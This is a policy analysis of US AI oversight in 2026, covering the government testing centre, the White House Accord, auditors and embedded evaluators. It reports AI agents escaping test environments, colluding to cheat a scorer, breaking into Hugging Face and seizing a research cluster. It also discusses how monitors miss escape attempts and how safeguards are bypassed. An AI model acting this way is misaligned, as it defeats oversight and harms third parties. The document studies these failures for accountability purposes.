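On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible. The centre could still test models and share results within government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In May the Commerce Department had removed the part of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

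The centre's news list, which NIST maintains, has at least five new documents since the instruction. Two are the guidance on incidents and on uplift, and the other three assess Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers one of these models. An Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November was therefore too broad in stating that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

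| Published in 2026 | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai | Assessment of general ability, hacking, security and safeguards |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI | Assessment of hacking, with UK AISI |
| 17 September | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Assessment of hacking |
| Autumn | Preparing for and responding to incidents | Guidance |
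| 24 November | Measuring uplift | Draft guidance |

The centre has not published a report devoted to an American model since its o1 test of December 2024, so the only change in the public record is a gap of about five weeks without assessments. The instruction may have blocked reports that the centre was about to release, but these would not appear in the list. Public reports on individual American models had already stopped about a year and a half before June 2026.

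The pause still came at a bad time, because five developers had testing agreements with the centre by then and it had more to report than ever. Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August. Two of the Chinese assessments had already come out, so they presumably wanted something else.

The centre's reports still include American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations, earned 57% of the available credit on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. The centre tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot arrange, so it evidently still had special access to them.

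These comparisons show that the best American models are better at hacking than the Chinese ones, and that their safeguards block more biological questions. They reveal very little about the American models' faults. The joint report on Kimi K3 includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models, tested without some of the safeguards in their public versions, reached step 28.5 on average. That result is more alarming than Kimi K3's, but the testers published it only as a point of comparison.

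Researchers outside the centre use its reports on Chinese models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites the centre's September assessment alongside Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so readers have more reason to trust a government finding on the model than Anthropic's alone. The centre provides no equivalent check on what Anthropic says about its own models.

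NIST continues public evaluation elsewhere. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency launched a separate programme in July, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

### Two Anthropic models and the people who decided

Three days after the Journal's story, the government restricted two American models, and the centre played a small part in the decision. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and shared it with organisations that defend important software, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. In the second week of June the company released a public version with additional guardrails. The Commerce Department then used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to limit Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according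 to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released within days. Anthropic probably did so because a company selling to the public cannot easily check its customers' citizenship.

Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on its technical abilities. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. The decision came out of a contest between people close to the president, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to reopen access. The centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

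Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the government now had a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed one. If so, it is an unusual one, because licensing bodies normally publish their criteria and applicants who fail can find out why. Here, officials could stop a release without a published standard, and the staff who had the test results had no such power.

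OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their tests on these models also suggest that the centre had little influence. They list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US centre found. The centre's results are confidential, so it may have found faults that the developers fixed without crediting it. But the developers did credit UK AISI, which also depends on voluntary access.

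### The third name and the Super Intelligence Force

The centre got its third name in the autumn, after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence". The centre's duties stayed the same. NASA is revising its communications to match the new term (Friesen, 2024, *What is Super Intelligence?*, page since updated), which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

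On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before. In a statement to the Associated Press, the White House has since confirmed that the Force formally exists and that the president has asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks, but it did not answer specific questions about the centre. It is unclear how the Force and the centre will divide the work.

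Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The staff still formally belong to the Commerce Department. Reuters separately reported the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Informal arrangements are easy to set up and leave few records, so outsiders cannot tell who now sees the centre's findings first, or whether anyone at the White House can change them.

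### Security agencies and the White House as successors

The security agencies have taken over some of the testing of American models, but only for hacking ability. The White House has taken over much of the advisory work, because people close to the president now decide whose advice counts. Neither publishes findings on particular models. The centre still develops methods, and it still works with UK AISI, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows.

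| Test | Security agencies, led by the NSA | The White House |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Good, if the developer volunteers | Through the centre and the agencies |
| Independence | No income from developers, but the NSA has its own uses for hacking tools | Weak, because it wants American companies to win and has quarrelled with one of them |
| Competence | Strong on hacking, unproven on other dangers | Relies on other bodies' testers |
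| Openness | None, since the benchmark is classified | Very little |
| Permanence | The agencies will last, but the scheme rests on one order | Depends on the president |
| Power to make findings count | Limited, since a covered model can still go on sale | Strong, as Anthropic found in June |

The NSA probably knows more about breaking into computers than any other US organisation, and it can compare a model's attacks with real ones that it cannot discuss in public. It can also send its results to the clearing house that the June order called for, in which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would work with companies to find software flaws and get them patched.

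The NSA's independence is harder to judge. Developers do not pay it, so it has no commercial reason to be lenient. But it hacks foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to it. It might want to keep such a model for itself, or at least away from rivals, and the public would not know whether this had affected its judgement.

No law protects the scheme, so a later president could revoke the order in a day, and its funding depends on what Congress provides. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that the administration was withholding information about the voluntary framework, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

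The White House's independence is doubtful for two opposite reasons. On its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says that the country is in a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." Officials with that aim have a reason to play down faults in leading American models. They have also shown hostility to one American developer, Anthropic, so a sensible reader would question their motive if they announced that an Anthropic model was dangerous or that a competitor's model was safe.

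### Secret questions and secret results

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Developers may be more willing to hand over unreleased models if they know the results will stay private, and the order offers them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Published test questions also lose their value because developers can train models on them, deliberately or not.

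The GLM-5.2 assessment shows why private questions are useful. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When the centre tested it on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8. The gap was smaller on a public test of software repairs, 75% against 87%. The tests measure different skills, so secrecy may not explain all of the difference between the gaps, but the centre also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse at software engineering than the older Opus 4.6.

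The centre published the PortBench scores but kept the questions private, so protecting a test does not require hiding its results. The argument that scores would help criminals choose a model is also weak, because the centre published hacking scores for Mythos Preview five weeks after it was reportedly told to stop.

Mistakes are harder to correct when the results are secret. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in the centre's own report and 24% in its joint report with UK AISI about two weeks later. A difference in set-up could easily explain this small gap, but on a classified benchmark a gap of that size could determine whether a model crosses the NSA's threshold. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the company concerned may not see enough to object.

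Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 30 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. He asked the administration to let the centre resume publishing its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help everyone who builds or tests models, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had let American businesses avoid insecure Chinese products. He also welcomed the NSA's role and wanted it to work with the centre.

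The centre released its GLM-5.2 assessment 17 days after Budd's letter. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the release, but the outcome fits it closely, since Budd's main example was Chinese models and the public now hears about those. His request also left the administration free to decide what was possible. The case for reports on American models is at least as strong, because American hospitals and banks are much more likely to buy them and few outsiders can test them as thoroughly as the centre can.

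### Closeness to the president

Some people think the centre would gain from working nearer to the president, because it could become more prominent and perhaps get more money, the Associated Press reported. The events of June support the point about prominence, since the centre had tested Anthropic's model but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. The British example is also encouraging. UK AISI was promised extra funding within months of joining the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

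There is no sign yet of extra money for the centre. Its annual allocation was still $10 million in November, although OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. OpenAI's endorsement is welcome, but the company risks little by offering it while the centre can neither block a release nor publish its findings.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for the use of science in policy, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to do this work. The removal of Burns after four days gives the critics' worry some support, because it suggests that the White House is willing to overrule a technical appointment for political reasons.

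The British and American moves also differ in form. The UK government announced UK AISI's transfer, and the institute has kept publishing. The American request was informal and came after an instruction to stop reporting on models. The US centre's acting director also runs another organisation, so if a White House official asked staff at the centre to soften a finding, there would be no full-time director to refuse.

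## AI companies and the auditors they pay

Since the US centre publishes no reports on individual American models, the public learns about the dangers of those models mostly from the companies that build them. Developers test a model repeatedly during training and again before release. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities they would consider dangerous, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and the precautions they will take if a model acquires those abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Developers usually publish a report on test results and safeguards, often called a system card, with each major model.

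No outsider has access to an AI company's models comparable to that of its own staff, who can test unfinished versions, switch off the safeguards, read the training data and fix faults before anyone else hears of them. But the company also chooses the tests, decides which results to publish, and can rewrite its safety framework if a threshold becomes inconvenient.

### What a reader can check

Readers can check some claims in these reports better than others. The US centre could test Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2's coding ability, for example, and any customer with access to the models could have made a rougher comparison.

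Claims about events inside a company are much harder to check. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The owners of those systems could search their logs for traces of the intrusion, but an ordinary reader can't confirm that there were only four cases. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures, but a company that monitored its tests less carefully would have had less to disclose.

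Faults can also go unreported because managers do not act on staff warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months earlier and that the company had ignored them. According to Duball, emails seen by the newspaper showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A table of test scores would not show the ignored concerns or the inadequate checks.

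Internal testing sometimes stops a release. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No US agency has clear legal authority to order such a halt on safety grounds, so the company's own judgement was probably the only safeguard available in time. The company can also relax that safeguard when a competitor is about to release something better.

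### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI's halt, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so later lists of signatories name SpaceX instead. The accord has one page of text and one of signatures, and commits the companies to four layers of control.

The companies promise internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its makers intend (its alignment), during training and deployment. These controls have to cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems found. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board of directors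 receives reports from all of these people and has to make sure the company deals with the faults.

Large banks manage risk in much the same way, with one group running the controls and others checking them. The arrangement is sensible and could correct the failure reported at OpenAI, because a warning that managers ignored could still reach the board. But NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

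The Accord creates no legal duty, though according to its text it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" in time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also predicted the companies would be "policing each other". Earlier that day, he had said the government would not support "guardrails" on AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological advances had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". A law based on the Accord therefore seems unlikely soon.

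Trump argued that AI models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. The US centre has completed dozens of evaluations, which is evidence against this. The centre's testing agreements cover a different group of companies from the Accord. Microsoft had an agreement with the centre in May but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers with testing agreements.

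Duball reported that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people misusing AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it is the most obvious agency to act against a developer that broke a public promise about safety.

### The December timetable

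The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan names four other officials who attended, none of whom works at the US centre.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor safety |
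| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to adopt the standards the auditors will use. An auditor could spend that month learning how the company works. It might also help write the standards, and would then be checking its own work a few months later. The standards are internal, so each company can set its own minimum. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but set no date for finishing them.

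The White House named no auditors and gave no contract terms when it announced the dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI and Anthropic have already brought outside evaluators, some from non-profit groups, into their companies. Because the Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a developer could perhaps meet the deadline by naming a group it already works with.

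Under the Accord, auditors report to the board committee. Mascellino's account of the terms includes no promise to share the reports with the government, customers or the public. A company may publish a summary, as many do after assessments of how they protect customers' data, but it would presumably choose the wording itself.

Commercial firms are preparing for the work. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, has published advice for company directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), and would benefit if boards decided they needed more help. The American accountants' professional body has joined with a company called AIUC to offer a product that combines SOC 2, an established examination of how a firm protects data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing improves on an annual check, but the product seems to be meant mainly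 for businesses that sell or use AI agents, and it probably would not show whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

### Checking a control and testing a model

An audit of a company's controls and a test of its model can reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, promises that a monitoring program will watch every session in its test environments and that staff will review each alert within 24 hours. An external auditor picks 60 alerts from the past three months and finds that staff reviewed 57 of them on time. The board committee is pleased when the auditor reports that the control worked in 95% of cases and recommends better weekend cover.

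A tester then stages 40 attempts by the model to reach an outside computer. The monitor raises an alert for 26 of them, or 65%. If staff review 95% of those alerts on time, about 62% of all attempts get a prompt review. The auditor's figure was accurate, but it left out the 14 missed attempts because they produced no alerts to sample.

If Larkfield had promised that its monitor would catch 90% of attempts, the auditor would have had to measure the catch rate and report a failure. Larkfield got a better report by making a weaker promise. Without agreed criteria, an auditor can check a company only against its own promises, so the company has a reason to promise procedures rather than results.

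The Accord does include one promise about results, that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. But it gives no measure of compliance. If a model breaks into a system once in 10,000 attempts, one auditor could call that a breach and another an excellent record.

An audit can cover a year of a company's behaviour, whereas a test shows how the model behaved in the week of the test. If Larkfield's staff stopped reading alerts every time a release was close, an auditor with the logs would notice and a visiting tester might not. Audits depend on the company keeping good records, however. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies make records at the time and someone truly independent verifies them. An auditor who arrives after an incident and finds no logs can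 do little except interview people who have a reason to remember events favourably.

Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit opinion always describes a past period, and by the time a board reads it, the company may have replaced the model. An opinion on controls should stay useful longer than a test result, since the same staff and monitoring program will probably handle the next model. But a monitor that worked on one model could fail on a more capable successor.

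### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

The developer decides whom to hire, what the auditor will examine and whether to renew the contract. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the client, and if the auditor overlooks them, nobody may find out because the report is private. Only six companies have signed the Accord, so losing one could cost a specialist firm a large share of its income. The Business Index, a newsletter, asked in *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) whether auditors can stay independent when the laboratories pay them.

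If honest auditors use different methods, some will produce milder findings than others. A developer that chooses those auditors, or keeps rehiring them, will get a favourable report that the auditors believe is accurate.

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested the argument in a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they published in 2013. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

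The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the safety of an AI model. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than the usual appeals to common sense, and it suggests that the incentive problem is serious and fixable.

Concern for reputation does not always prevent bad company-paid audits, although defenders of such audits can argue that an auditor with many clients would be foolish to risk all of them to please one. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved misleading accounts for Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The scandal destroyed Andersen in 2002, too late to help Enron's shareholders. Reputation also works more slowly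 when reports are private, because outsiders learn that a report was wrong only after an accident.

An auditor's reputation depends on more than its accuracy. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some outside evaluators had come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on AI safety. A developer that wants to avoid a political argument could therefore prefer a large accounting firm to a specialist group with more experience of testing models.

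Accreditation is another possible safeguard. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that excluded unaccredited competitors. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she points out that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

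These proposals are reasonable even though Desai has a stake in them. Desai also concedes that expertise in auditing does not qualify someone to assess every part of an AI system, and warns that costly assessments could shut out smaller developers. But accreditation shows buyers only that an auditor follows an agreed method, and nobody has yet agreed on one for frontier models. The British forensic laboratory Randox held its accreditation throughout the period when its staff were suspected of altering drug-test data.

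Liability may give developers a stronger reason to want an honest audit, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause should want to find faults early. Trump told reporters that if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake". Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

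But fear of lawsuits could also make a developer want less in writing. If an auditor reports a fault and the company releases the model anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer may obtain the report and show it to a jury, so a cautious legal department could press for a narrow audit. AI auditors also face less legal risk than financial auditors do. Investors who relied on a published audit opinion can sometimes sue the firm that signed it, but members of the public cannot have relied on a report they never saw.

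The best argument for company-paid audits is that companies have chosen and paid their financial auditors for decades, and investors still find the accounts useful. But in the United States, this system depends heavily on law. Companies with publicly traded shares must publish audited accounts, and auditors check them against accounting rules that apply to everyone. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a supervisory board that inspects audit firms.

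The Accord has an equivalent for only one of these protections, the committee of directors, and Mascellino's account of its terms does not mention who chooses the auditor. The companies could let the committee choose the auditor without waiting for a law. The English system for auditing local government went further by giving the choice to an outside body.

| Test | Developers' own testing | External auditors under the Accord |
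|---|---|---|
| Access | The best available, including unfinished models | Depends on each contract |
| Independence | None | Weak, since the company hires and pays them |
| Competence | Strong | Mixed, since few firms know both models and auditing |
| Openness | The company chooses what to publish | Reports go to a board committee |
| Permanence | Lasts while the company sees a benefit | Rests on a voluntary promise |
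| Power to make findings count | Strong if managers listen, since they can stop a release | Depends on the committee, and no regulator can insist |

### What developers ask of government

Some developers want an outside body with more authority than a hired auditor. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. OpenAI is also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on AI oversight, and has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

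These requests are partly self-interested. A company that tests carefully loses time to rivals that do not, so it benefits from a rule that covers everyone. Large developers would probably also have the most influence over an industry body's tests, and could afford them more easily than small competitors. A shared body could still help by setting one standard and stopping each developer from choosing its own auditor. But developers as a group would be in charge of the people testing them, unless someone else had power over the body.

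FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but the law requires most US brokers who deal with the public to join. It can fine them or expel them from the industry. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. A similar body for AI would need a law that made membership compulsory and a government agency able to judge its work.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, sets out a similar division of labour, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them while government bodies verify the claims. Ziosi reasons that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so officials would struggle to write good rules alone. But officials also need expertise to verify claims. The US centre is the obvious federal candidate to supervise an industry body, but it has $10 million a year, no permanent director and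 no legal right to see a model.

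## Non-profit evaluators and think tanks

Some outside evaluators do not charge the AI developers they examine. The best known is METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI agents can do with little supervision. It became a separate organisation in December 2023, and in 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, according to METR's *Updates*. METR also partners with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

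Third-party evaluators such as METR test AI models and the safeguards around them. Think tanks write policy proposals, estimate their costs and testify to Congress. Both are private and rely largely on donations, but they take over different functions. Evaluators can discover things about a model that nobody outside the company knew, and think tanks can advise senators on how to respond.

### Terms of access in autumn 2026

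Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deceiving their makers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Much of the danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it hoped to work as an evaluator inside a developer and soon did, but the argument is sound and also applies to the US centre's pre-deployment evaluations.

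Anthropic was the first to offer evaluators more access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let them work inside the company, and on 15 October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details but cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Its other evaluators, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower publishing rights.

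Three weeks later, METR published a test of these arrangements. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

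Readers therefore know roughly where the gap lies, which is more than most company reports tell them. But they cannot judge whether METR read the evidence correctly, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In September, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had already argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because developers do not make standard claims that anyone could check and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. On this view, outsiders need to see the evidence before they can develop standards.

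METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An auditor who reports only to a board committee could not have made this disagreement public.

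OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Under the terms announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each would work on an agreed subject and publish its own findings, while OpenAI could remove confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September.

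Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will check four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

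The rule about conversations could matter a great deal. If an Apollo researcher heard over lunch the kind of warnings that OpenAI staff reportedly gave before the Hugging Face break-in, the researcher would need a document or OpenAI's signature to report them.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. They have also provisionally agreed to a second test of OpenAI's monitoring system. In an earlier three-week exercise, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in that system.

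| Assessor | Developer | Type of organisation | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Non-profit | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Non-profit | Narrower rights than METR's |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Consultancy | Narrower rights than METR's |
| METR | OpenAI | Non-profit | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Non-profit | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
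| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Research group that also markets a monitoring product | As above, and OpenAI or other evidence must confirm what employees said |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Company | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its work for OpenAI is closer to consulting than to independent assessment. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a possible sale at that price would also give Goodfire an obvious reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

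### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face is the closest the AI industry has come to an air-crash investigation. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of the agents found a way to communicate, worked together to cheat on the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

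OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and gave the team about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team noted in its drafts that the records had gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and eventually shared about 1,300 records, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board for the week in question.

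About 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check their methods. Most observers had assumed that the agents were after the answers to the test, which they could already work out. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, a column by a journalist who had repeated the mistaken explanation, credits the investigation with correcting it. No law had required OpenAI to allow that investigation.

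The team could not read so much material in six days, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR warned that the model had made errors and had sometimes described misconduct too charitably, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. A public investigator would have faced the same volume of records but could have taken longer to review them.

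In July METR had set out its requirements for a thorough investigation, which The Decoder reported included complete records, interviews, the ability to run every model involved and a way to search the training data. At OpenAI the team got nearly complete records and the interviews. It could not run the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, and OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to that model. The team did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

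METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the period for the inquiry, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI says agents gained full control of one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, so METR's inquiry did not cover the most worrying part of the affair for OpenAI's own security.

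The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena records and choose its own questions. When it sends the Transportation Secretary a recommendation, the Secretary must reply within 90 days. METR could only ask for records, and OpenAI did not have to reply to its findings. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR could disclose whether the removed material was important to its conclusions.

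METR also acknowledged, to its credit, that wanting developers to invite investigators in again had influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. It stood by its conclusions. A crash investigator with legal powers would not face this pressure, because it does not need an invitation.

Congress soon found that a private inquiry could also hinder its own. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, asked OpenAI for its logs of the incidents. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not released them and had instead pointed him to METR's report and OpenAI's own publications. In September, Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) described METR's investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. By then, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was pursuing the matter in the Senate, where committees can issue subpoenas.

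### What think tanks supply

Think tanks work mostly from public documents, so a developer cannot block their work by refusing access. IFP's estimate that the US centre needs at least $84 million a year is a good example of what they do well. The administration had published the centre's duties and Congress its budget, so anyone who knew what AI specialists earn could compare the two. An official at the centre might know the costs better, but would find it much harder to say in public that the president's request was too small.

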